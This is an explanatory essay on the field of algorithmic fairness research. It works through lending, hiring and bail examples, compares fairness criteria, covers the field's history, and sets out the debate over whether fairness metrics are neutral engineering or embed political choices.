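# Is Fairness Research in Machine Learning Objective Engineering, or Shaped by Politics and Careers?

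## What fairness research is and what is in dispute

Fairness research in machine learning studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently without good reason, and how to measure and correct such differences. Machine learning software works out a decision rule from past examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score borrowers, employers use it to sort job applications, and some courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists work in the field. Its main meeting since 2018 has been FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

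Members and critics of fairness research disagree about what kind of work it is. Some regard it as engineering with measurable criteria. Others think that advocacy, company money, public attention or academic careers determine much of the work before any measurement takes place.

### How a lending model can treat groups differently

Suppose a bank trains a model on its old loan files to predict which applicants will repay, and approves everyone whose score meets a cutoff. The model can disadvantage a protected group even if nobody at the bank intends to discriminate by race and the files don't record race. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, by which the law or the researchers forbid unjustified differences.

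The past records a model learns from may be the cause. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) gives an invented example from New York, in which 25% of the city's residents are classed as bad credit, but 95% are in one neighbourhood. Census figures show that 80% of that neighbourhood's residents are Black. Out of every 100 residents there, 95 are classed as bad credit and only 20 are not Black, so at least 75 of the 80 Black residents, or 94%, must be in the bad-credit class. A model trained on these records will learn to refuse applicants from the neighbourhood, and deleting race from the files changes nothing, because the address carries the same information.

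The bank must also choose a target variable, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The concept of "creditworthiness" doesn't settle this choice, because lenders created it for their own purposes and it is not a property that people simply have or lack (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as in default if they left a debt on any account unpaid for 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. By that definition, people with a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, have an 18% default rate, but their chance of defaulting on an individual new loan is about 2%. A bank that trains its model on the broader definition will penalize people for unpaid debts that have little to do with the loan it is offering.

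Even with clean data and an agreed target, a model's mistakes can affect some groups more than others. When Hardt and colleagues applied one credit-score cutoff to everyone, Black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian non-defaulters. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups than for the white majority.

### The criteria as fractions

A fairness criterion is a formal condition that a decision system must meet to count as fair, and a fairness metric measures how far the system is from meeting it. An audit tests a working system by comparing its results across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria. Barocas and colleagues sort them into three families, which require groups to have equal acceptance rates, equal error rates, or equal frequencies of the outcome among people with the same score.

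An imaginary bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 80 would repay and 20 would default; in group B, 40 would repay and 60 would default. The bank approves 60 of the repayers and 5 of the defaulters in group A, and 30 of the repayers and 15 of the defaulters in group B.

| Quantity | Fraction | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | repayers / all applicants | 80/100 = 80% | 40/100 = 40% | none |
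| Selection rate | approved / all applicants | 65/100 = 65% | 45/100 = 45% | demographic parity |
| True positive rate | approved repayers / all repayers | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% | equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters / all defaulters | 5/20 = 25% | 15/60 = 25% | equal false positive rates |
| Predictive value | approved repayers / all approved | 60/65 = 92% | 30/45 = 67% | predictive parity |

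The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome being predicted, here repayment. Demographic parity requires the bank to select the same share of every group. Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of qualified people, here those who would repay, in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged. Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in every group.

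A "flag" is a positive prediction, which in lending means approval. In criminal justice it usually marks a person as dangerous, so a false positive harms that person, while in lending a false positive gets the person a loan. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

The imaginary bank meets equal opportunity exactly. Its false positive rates also match, a combination that Hardt and colleagues named equalized odds. It misses demographic parity by 20 points and predictive parity by more than that, because the groups have different base rates, not because of an arithmetic error. Real scores show similar gaps. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), which uses statistics from the same 2003 credit data, reports that a rule built only for accuracy had a predictive value of 0.91 for white people and 0.79 for Black people. A rule that gave both groups 0.91,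 and also equalized the share of refused people who would have repaid, lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%.

### From employment tests to FAccT

Several of these criteria are about fifty years old. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that receive federal money, and people immediately began to ask whether hiring and admission tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of test bias, under which a test is biased for members of a group if its predictions for them are consistently too high or too low. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than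 they earned.

Cleary, who worked for the test maker Educational Testing Service, treated fairness as a property of the test, while Robert Thorndike, Robert Linn and Nancy Cole treated it as a property of how the test is used. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that Cleary's employer may explain the difference, since a test maker may not know who will take the test or how many places a college can offer. This is an early case of framing, which means choosing what the problem is before measuring anything.

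Researchers developed formulas for test fairness in the 1970s. In 1971 Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into one notation and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Darlington also briefly mentioned a condition close to demographic parity. In 1973 Cole proposed what researchers now call equal opportunity, and Linn described predictive parity without advocating it. A leading measurement journal devoted its March 1976 issue to the subject, but work on quantitative definitions largely stopped after that. Cole later called the results "ultimately disappointing", because nobody had found an agreed way to determine whether a test is fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the work had drifted away from the practical needs of politics and the law. Practice developed separately from this research.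 In 1981 the federal employment service began to rank applicants within their own ethnic group, and Congress banned the method in 1991.

Computer scientists took up the problem again in 2008. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini searched a German credit dataset for rules that put protected groups at a disadvantage. They showed that removing sensitive attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, in print 2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues defined fairness by comparing individual applicants, using a measure of how similar any two are for the task at hand. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on that measure, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Within that limit, a standard optimization method finds the rule that best serves the lender's interests.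 Dwork and colleagues expected an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organization, to supply the similarity measure. They rejected demographic parity as a sufficient definition of fairness because a lender could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another.

In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a report on the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal that December, the blogger mathbabe recalls that in 2011 nobody else seemed to be thinking about these questions. The workshop's official description, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the event as a response to a White House report that had called for more technical expertise to fight discrimination. One of its questions to researchers was "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" The FAT*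 Conference (2018), which grew out of this and similar workshops, first met at New York University in February 2018 and was later renamed FAccT. The workshop series continued, with a fifth FAT/ML meeting in Stockholm (2018) that July. Lenders and Oloo collected 1,570 papers for *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024).

Government thus prompted both the testing research of the 1960s and the workshop of 2014, and this timing suggests that outside forces influence when people work on fairness. But researchers working four decades apart arrived at some of the same formulas, which suggests that the mathematics, at least, is partly independent of its period.

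### Three senses of "objective"

Calling this research objective may mean that others can reproduce its results, that the results are free of anyone's values, or that they describe something real. A finding can be objective in one of these senses but not in another.

Reproducibility is the easiest to establish. Every line of the table above can be calculated from eight counts, which divide the applicants in each of two groups by whether they were approved or refused and whether they are repayers or defaulters. Two analysts with opposite politics will compute the same fractions from those counts.

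They may still disagree about whether the bank is fair. One cares most about reliable applicants who get turned down, and by that measure sees the two groups treated equally. The other thinks an approval should mean the same thing in both groups, and sees a large gap. A calculation can be reproducible and still depend on a value judgment like this. Test researchers noticed this early. "Values are implicit in the models," Linn wrote in 1976, and wanted people to deal with those values explicitly.

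A number may also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Barocas and colleagues give the example of criminal risk scores. Nobody can directly observe who committed a crime, so developers use arrests, which partly reflect how the police behave. By contrast, courts can accurately record whether someone fails to appear. But even with accurate records, no test that looks only at outcomes, scores and group membership can distinguish between two situations that Hardt and colleagues describe. In one, the most accurate score uses race itself or a close stand-in for it, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only income, which predicts repayment directly and happens to differ by race. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second.

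### Four questions and four views

The dispute about the field contains four questions, and the answer to one does not fix the answers to the others.

Once a fairness criterion is fixed, whether it has been measured soundly is a matter of statistics and data collection. A lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so some outcome data are usually missing. Small groups are also hard to measure. If 80% of a group's approved borrowers repay in the long run, the repayment rate in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about nine points by chance, while the rate in a sample of 2,000 will seldom be off by more than two. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard metrics often show violations in small subgroups that are essentially noise, and also miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical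 test that adapts to group size. Errors like these have technical remedies that do not depend on one's view of justice.

Data can show how much profit a lender would lose under each fairness criterion. Hardt and colleagues calculated that, in the 2003 credit data, a single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, and demographic parity kept 69.8%. It is much less clear that such figures can determine which criterion a lender or legislature should choose. The best-known dispute in the field, over the COMPAS risk scores used in American courts, was largely about which criterion should count.

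One dispute is over whether incentives decide which problems researchers study. These incentives need not be political or financial. Barocas and colleagues observe that demographic parity is popular partly because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied the FAccT conference, with which they were affiliated. They found an outsized focus on quantitative fairness work, which left less attention for policy and governance, and recorded members' worries about ties to industry.

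The charge that incentives change results is more serious than the charge that they influence which topics are studied, and it needs different evidence. A company may pay for research on lending because the topic suits it, and the researchers may still report the correct error rates. Counting topics cannot show whether anyone distorted a finding. That would require comparing what teams with different funding or views conclude from the same data, or finding results that someone withheld.

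Four views of the field recur in the debate. The first is that fairness is an engineering problem, in which researchers state a criterion precisely, measure how far a system falls short and fix it. The second is that every fairness measure contains a political choice about whose losses matter. The third is that advocacy and researchers' own politics have steered which questions they ask and how they frame them. The fourth, the charge of corporate capture, is that companies steer the agenda through money, jobs and access to data, and so keep the field away from politics.

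## The view that fairness is an engineering problem

Researchers who treat fairness as an engineering problem propose a division of labour. Society, through its legislatures, regulators and courts, decides what the people affected by a system are owed. Computer scientists then state that goal exactly, work out what must be given up to achieve it, and check whether a given system meets it. These researchers do not expect to use mathematics to determine what justice requires of a bank or a court.

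Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, made this case for general readers in their book *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019). A learning program optimizes only the quantity its designers give it, so designers who want a fair model have to specify fairness as precisely as they specify accuracy. Doing so usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Kearns and Roth want engineers to chart the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy, discard any model that is both less fair and less accurate than another, and leave the choice among the rest to people.

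Cynthia Dwork, who led the 2011 work on treating similar applicants similarly, has worked on the theory behind this programme. *Highlights of Recent Developments in Algorithmic Fairness*, the abstract of her 2019 talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes two difficulties. Criteria that compare groups can conflict with one another, and criteria that compare individuals need a measure of similarity that is usually missing. The abstract also lists advances, including methods that construct such a measure by asking a human expert relatively few questions, which reduces the number of judgments the expert has to make but still relies on them.

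By 2021 this approach had many critics within the field. On 9 March that year Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave a keynote at FAccT called "In Praise of (Flawed) Mathematical Models". The organizers had set the meeting in the context of "a worldwide reckoning with racism" (ACM FAccT, 2021). *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 lecture by Dwork as a defence of mathematical rigour and Ligett's keynote as an urgent call not to discredit it. The critics it describes think computational methods engage too little with the reality of an unequal society. Statisticians have long answered such complaints by saying that every model leaves something out, and that a model is worth having if people make better decisions with it than without it.

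Mathematically minded researchers also have their own meeting, the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC). The Italian institute ISTI-CNR describes it as "a forum for mathematical research in computation and society writ large" in its notice of the June 2020 meeting, *Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing FORC*. Ligett chaired the symposium's programme in 2021, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The seventh meeting took place at Harvard in June 2026, and its proceedings, *7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (Lin, 2026), list theory of computation first among their subjects.

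### A cutoff for each group

The method that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016 is a small, complete example of the division of labour. Somebody chooses the criterion of equal opportunity, under which people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The bank can do the rest by calculation, without retraining its model. It needs only past borrowers' scores, groups and repayment records, and it can work from totals rather than individual files.

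The imaginary bank from the previous section, which had 100 applicants in each group, could have made its decisions this way. Suppose its applicants have the scores below, each repaid loan earns $100, and each default costs $200.

| Score | Group A: repayers | Group A: defaulters | Group B: repayers | Group B: defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | 40 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 650–699 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
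| 600–649 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Below 600 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 45 |

The bank first works out what share of each group's repayers would qualify at each cutoff. With a cutoff of 650 for everyone, 60 of the 80 repayers in group A qualify (75%), but only 20 of the 40 in group B (50%). That cutoff is also the most profitable one the bank could apply to everyone. The bank makes 80 good loans and 10 bad ones, and earns $6,000.

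It then looks for pairs of cutoffs that give repayers in both groups the same chance of approval. A cutoff of 700 for group A and 650 for group B approves half the repayers in each group and earns $4,600. A cutoff of 650 for group A and 600 for group B approves three quarters of the repayers in each group and earns $5,000. Approving everybody would also treat repayers equally but would lose $4,000.

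Finally, the bank picks the most profitable of these pairs, 650 and 600. Its approvals now match those in the earlier table. It lends to 20 more people in group B than it did with the single cutoff. Ten of them repay and ten default, which costs the bank $1,000. Real scores take many more than four values, but Hardt and colleagues show that the cost curve has a shape that lets a computer find the best pair quickly.

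The calculation rules out the pair that earns $4,600, because another pair is just as equal and earns more. It doesn't show whether $6,000 with a 25-point gap is better than $5,000 with no gap. It also doesn't show whether a group A applicant with a score of 620 is right to complain when the bank refuses them but approves a group B applicant with the same score.

In real data, the false positive rates will seldom match as they do here, so a bank that wants equalized odds may need two cutoffs per group and a lottery for applicants who score between them. On the 2003 American credit scores, equalized odds, the stricter rule, kept 80.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as it classified the group whose repayment the scores predicted worst.

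Hardt and colleagues also argue that lenders, rather than borrowers, should bear the burden of bad predictions. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to learn how to judge a small group accurately, so reliable borrowers in that group can be denied loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money when its predictions are poor, and it can reduce those losses by collecting better data. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it predicts how lenders would respond, and the credit data cannot test that prediction.

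### A worked audit

Engineers also check decisions that others have made. Suppose an employer selects 48 of 120 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio between them is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines include a rule of thumb for such ratios, the "four-fifths rule". *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, a US computing research body, describes the rule. If a protected group's selection rate is below four fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate, this counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer fails this test with a ratio of 0.75.

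A statistician would ask how easily chance could produce the same gap. The employer selected 78 of 220 applicants overall, or 35.5%. If both groups really had that chance of selection, the difference between their rates would typically vary by

√(0.355 × 0.645 × (1/120 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The observed difference of 10 points is about 1.5 times as large (z ≈ 1.5). Chance alone would produce a gap of at least this size, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when z is above 1.96, so this one is not. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.5-point advantage for the second group to a 22.5-point advantage for the first.

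The employer therefore fails one common test and passes another, and neither result is an error. The four-fifths guideline depends on the size of the gap, regardless of the number of applicants, while the significance test also depends heavily on that number. If the employer had selected two more people from the second group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be about 4.9. The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. An employer that selects 8,000 of 20,000 applicants from one group and 7,800 of 20,000 from another has a ratio of 0.975, far above the guideline, but the difference is statistically significant.

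An auditor cannot tell from these figures which test should count, how large a gap matters, or which groups to compare. Somebody has to decide these points before the audit, because an auditor who has already seen the numbers can pick the test that gives the answer the client or the critic wants. Federal agencies recognized part of this problem when they issued the guideline in 1978. They allowed that a ratio below four fifths might not show adverse impact if it was based on small numbers, and that a ratio above four fifths might show it if the difference was both statistically and practically significant.

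### Bail judges and an algorithm

The engineering view is most persuasive when the alternative to a formula is a person whose decisions are worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether judges' bail decisions are worse than a formula's. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The data covered about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In the main results, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required bail judges to consider.

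The comparison is difficult because there is no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released. One strategy that Kleinberg and colleagues used relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, let the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Both groups' outcomes are on record because everyone in them was released.

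In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that these gains were possible while racial disparities also fell. This last result matters a great deal to the engineers because if both the algorithm and the judges fall short of some fairness criterion, and the algorithm jails fewer people with smaller disparities, then rejecting it as unfair leaves defendants with a less fair system.

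The large figures still come from simulations. They depend partly on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and they assume that courts follow the algorithm. In practice, a judge sees a recommendation and may ignore it, so the final decisions can violate a fairness criterion that the algorithm meets. CCC cites a study of sentencing in Virginia in which only some judges appeared to use the risk scores they received, and an online experiment in which participants were more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimate when the defendant was Black.

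Later evidence from working courts suggests that judges' overrides are a large part of why introducing the formula may not bring the simulated gains. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which supports the claim that the formula predicts better than most judges.

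### Where the methods stood in 2025 and 2026

An audit of selection rates can reveal a racial gap but can't establish whether there was a good reason for it. To find out, analysts usually compare people who are alike in every recorded respect except race. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can hide discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule kept most Black employees out and had little to do with the work. An analyst who compared only employees with the same schooling would have seen a smaller racial gap, because that comparison leaves out the harm caused by the diploma rule.

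Jung and colleagues instead use all the recorded details to estimate the one thing that could justify the decision, such as an applicant's productivity or a borrower's likely repayment. They then compare how often people with the same estimate but from different groups receive the decision. Finally, they calculate how far the result could shift if the estimates are wrong.

They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is armed, and 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Adjusting for all recorded details, as the conventional method does, shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. Among people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon,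 the gap is about 15 points. This is larger than the raw difference because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were on average more likely to be armed. The conventional method understates the gap because it adjusts for details such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race and do little to predict weapons.

Nobody knows which of the people officers didn't frisk had weapons, so the risk estimates could be wrong. To see how much this matters, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 important items from the records and measured how much the estimates changed. Even with errors of that size, the gap would be at least 7.5 points for both groups.

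In the same analysis, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians at low levels of risk, and less often at high levels. Whether the practice harmed one group more than the other therefore depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule for doing so. Courts have also largely left open whether an agency must adopt a more efficient tool that would reduce disparities. The method also requires an outcome that people can define, and college admissions may not have one, because admissions officers weigh several aims that are hard to quantify.

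Companies have taken up a different part of this research. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Fairness theorists extended this into multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models, producing more than a million predictions a second. The program takes an existing model's predictions together with features such as age and country, finds combinations where the predictions are systematically too high or too low, and corrects those predictions. It repeats this until the corrections stop improving predictions on data held back for checking.

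In live trials on 27 models, the method significantly outperformed a standard recalibration technique on 24. Across more than 120 models on another internal system, it improved a common measure of prediction error for 88.7%. Fairness and accuracy can evidently improve together, as Hardt and colleagues hoped when they chose a criterion that a perfectly accurate model would satisfy. But Meta was measuring how well its own models predict, not whether any group of users was better off.

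Tax and colleagues also explain that companies had made little use of earlier versions because engineers had to define the protected groups themselves, and often had no settled list or had one that changed with law and policy. MCGrad needs only the features, which makes it much easier to adopt. Tax and colleagues note that some engineers want better predictions without giving any particular group priority. A company can therefore use a fairness technique on a large scale without anyone having decided whom it should protect, a decision that the engineering view leaves to society.

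### A precise answer to the wrong question

Kearns and Roth's division of labour assumes that engineers are given a goal that is already roughly well formulated. Discussions at CCC's workshop, in which Roth and Ligett both took part, cast doubt on this. Throughout, participants were concerned that researchers define the choices before them too narrowly. Picking the best-qualified applicants fairly does nothing for people whose disadvantages kept them from applying. Predicting who will miss a bail hearing is a different task from finding out why people miss hearings.

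The bail example bears directly on the New York results. Some defendants may miss court because they cannot get time off work or find childcare. An algorithm that ranks defendants by risk can identify them accurately, with equal error rates for every race, but the court will still be choosing between release and jail. If the court asked why they missed hearings, it might instead make it easier for them to attend. Improving the ranking would not reveal this option, because it is not among the outcomes the algorithm compares.

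CCC also pointed out that two algorithms can have identical false positive and false negative rates but make their mistakes on very different people. A specification that sets only the rates does not determine whom the errors affect, and the consequences for those people can differ greatly.

The engineers have a good reply to part of this. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant is already making a prediction, usually without writing it down. CCC itself observed that its concerns apply equally to unaided human decisions, as do the proofs that some fairness criteria conflict. Once a court has to state what it wants to predict, outsiders can object to its choice. They can point out that the New York algorithm learned mainly from missed court dates, and argue that violence matters more. Nobody can examine a judge's private sense of who is dangerous in the same way. Hardt and colleagues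 likewise claimed only that their own criterion identifies cases that people who know the field should investigate. They wrote that neither meeting the criterion nor violating it proves whether a system is fair.

The wider question can also be studied through measurement, and this is still engineering, with a better-chosen goal. For example, a court can offer randomly chosen defendants help getting to hearings and count how many people in each group attend.

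The reply is weaker on attention. A court with a good tool for choosing between jail and release may stop looking for other options, and a researcher with a well-defined prediction problem may prefer it to a vague social one. Precise tools could crowd out better questions or help people notice them, depending on what institutions do after adopting the tools. In 2019, CCC found little research that measured how automated decisions affect outcomes.

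## The view that every fairness measure contains a political choice

Some engineers expect society to choose a fairness criterion before they do the calculations. Critics reply that by then somebody has already chosen the groups to compare, the outcome to predict, the standard of comparison and the boundary of the system. People can use data to inform these choices, but data alone can't settle them. Critics call the choices political, even when nobody involved has a party or a cause in mind, because each one also benefits some people at the expense of others.

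The criticism comes from philosophy, law, anthropology and several other disciplines. In *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg sorts it into nine themes, including how researchers define fairness, how they formulate problems, and the absence of democratic deliberation.

### Who counts as a good employee?

A hypothetical retail chain wants a program to shortlist applicants for sales jobs. It has records of 200 men and 200 women it hired, and it must tell the program which of them were good employees. It decides to count as good everyone who was promoted within three years, which gives 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%).

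The chain could have counted sales instead. In each group 100 people met their sales targets, so by that definition the men and women were equally good. A program that picked exactly the people who won promotion would satisfy equal opportunity by the chain's own definition, because it would find every good employee of either sex. With sales as the outcome, the same picks would miss equal opportunity by 20 percentage points, because only 35 of the 100 women who met their targets won promotion, compared with 55 of the 100 men. The records establish these results but not whether the chain should value sales or the things its managers reward, which may include useful work that sales figures miss.

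The choice of groups matters just as much. Of the 200 women, 100 had young children, and 10 of them were promoted, compared with 30 of the other 100. Women without young children were therefore promoted at the same rate as the men. An analyst who compares only men with women will report a 10-point gap and miss that it comes entirely from the lower rate among mothers of young children.

Now the chain uses its program on 1,000 new applicants, 700 men and 300 women, and shortlists 10% of each. The shortlist is 30% women, like the applicants, but half the adults in the area are women, so the shortlist is 20 percentage points below the local population. Someone who thinks the chain is responsible only for how it treats applicants will prefer to compare the shortlist with the applicants, while someone who suspects that its advertisements put women off will prefer to compare it with the local population.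 The chain may want to compare the program with the managers who used to read the applications, and the program could easily do better than they did while the shortlist still has few women.

Finally, managers interview the 70 men and 30 women on the shortlist and hire 28 of the men and 6 of the women. The program has met demographic parity, but over the whole hiring process, 4% of the men who applied got jobs and 2% of the women did. Whether "the system" is fair depends on whether it includes the managers.

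Two honest analysts could reach opposite conclusions from these records, and more records of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement. Some choices can still be sounder than others. For example, if promotions turned out to depend mostly on which branch had a vacancy, that would be a good reason to stop treating promotion as a sign of quality.

### Measuring something people disagree about

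Social scientists have methods for testing choices about how to measure something, and Jacobs and Wallach brought these methods to fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They distinguish a construct, an abstract quality such as being a good employee, from its operationalization, which is what people record in its place, such as promotion. They trace many of the harms described in the fairness literature to mismatches between the two.

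Even height involves assumptions, such as whether to count shoes and hair. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors are random and average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. But people on dating websites overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more than women, so collecting more profiles won't remove the error. The retail chain has the same problem if its managers rate women half a point too low. A million such ratings would give a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

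A measure should be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A measure should also be valid, and Jacobs and Wallach list seven things to check. The first three are whether the results look plausible, whether the measure covers the whole construct, and whether it agrees with other sound measures. The next three are whether it avoids picking up something else, whether it predicts related facts, and whether it supports well-founded hypotheses. The last is how using the measure affects people.

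Some American health programmes failed several of these checks. They were meant to give extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, but they used models that predicted costs instead of needs. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally needy white patients. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Researchers could show that this was a mistake without settling what justice requires, because the programmes already had a stated aim.

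Fairness itself is harder to measure because it is what Jacobs and Wallach call "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Two researchers with rival formulas may be trying to measure the same thing, in which case the validity checks can help. But they may instead disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach see the dispute over COMPAS as a disagreement of this kind, and object that conducting such disputes in mathematics shuts out the people the systems affect. They also criticize a well-known framework for fair selection because it assumes an accurate way to get from an applicant's recorded features to their "true quality", which the retail chain does not have.

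Engineers have taken up at least part of this work. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide for the Fairlearn software toolkit, explains construct validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' output.

### Five traps

Computer science students learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blame this habit, called abstraction, for much of what goes wrong in fairness research. They wrote as members of the field and considered most of its individual papers excellent on their own terms. The table shows how the five traps they name apply to the retail chain.

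| Trap | What designers overlook | At the retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | People and institutions turn a program's output into a decision | Managers hire shortlisted men at twice the rate of shortlisted women |
| Portability | A tool built for one setting may mislead in another | A hospital buys the program to recruit nurses |
| Formalism | Fairness can depend on procedure and context, and people contest it | Selection rates match, but rejected applicants cannot challenge a mistake |
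| Ripple effect | A new tool changes how the people around it behave | Managers stop forming their own view of applicants |
| Solutionism | The best remedy may involve no technology | The chain could open management jobs to part-time staff |

The framing trap can arise when judges override a risk tool. Selbst and colleagues point out that the maker's guarantee to keep racial disparity below some percentage may be worthless if judges depart from the tool more often in certain kinds of case.

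Treating the four-fifths rule as a definition of discrimination is an example of the formalism trap. In American law, failing the rule is only the first step in a dispute. The employer can respond that its selection test is related to the job and necessary to the business. The other side can then point to an equally effective test that discriminates less and that the employer refused to use. A program that checks only the ratio of selection rates leaves out both of these later steps.

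Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model the whole of society, and recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one. The retail chain could easily do this by counting the people its managers hire as well as those its program shortlists, and an engineer would have no reason to object. But the chain can't determine by further counting what explanation or right of appeal it owes to the people it rejects.

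### Measuring the distance from a just world

Political philosophers approach injustice in two ways. In ideal theory, they describe a just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. In non-ideal theory, they start from an actual complaint, look for its causes, and ask who ought to address it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, regard most fairness metrics as small-scale applications of ideal theory. Researchers assume that in a fair world two groups would be equal in some respect, so they count any gap as unfairness and any narrowing of it as progress.

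Researchers can derive several metrics from the same ideal. If sex should be irrelevant to hiring, a researcher may require the same hiring rate for men and women, or may require only that sex has no causal effect on who is hired. An employer can meet one requirement and fail the other. If women have less management experience because earlier employers held them back, the researcher must still decide whether it is legitimate for sex to affect hiring through experience.

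Closing a gap without knowing its cause can also backfire. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm could not use applicants' sex but had to admit men and women at equal rates, so it relied on substitutes such as their chosen subfield. It favoured applicants in subfields that attracted many women, such as human–computer interaction, and penalized those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This equalized the overall rates but reduced women's chances of admission in the subfields where they were scarcest.

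Some wrongs don't involve a gap between groups. A judge who refuses parole to everybody, whatever the facts, treats every group equally but wrongs many of the prisoners. Fazelpour and Lipton still consider metrics useful for finding situations that deserve investigation. They object to researchers who call a metric a definition of fairness and then declare any algorithm that satisfies it fair.

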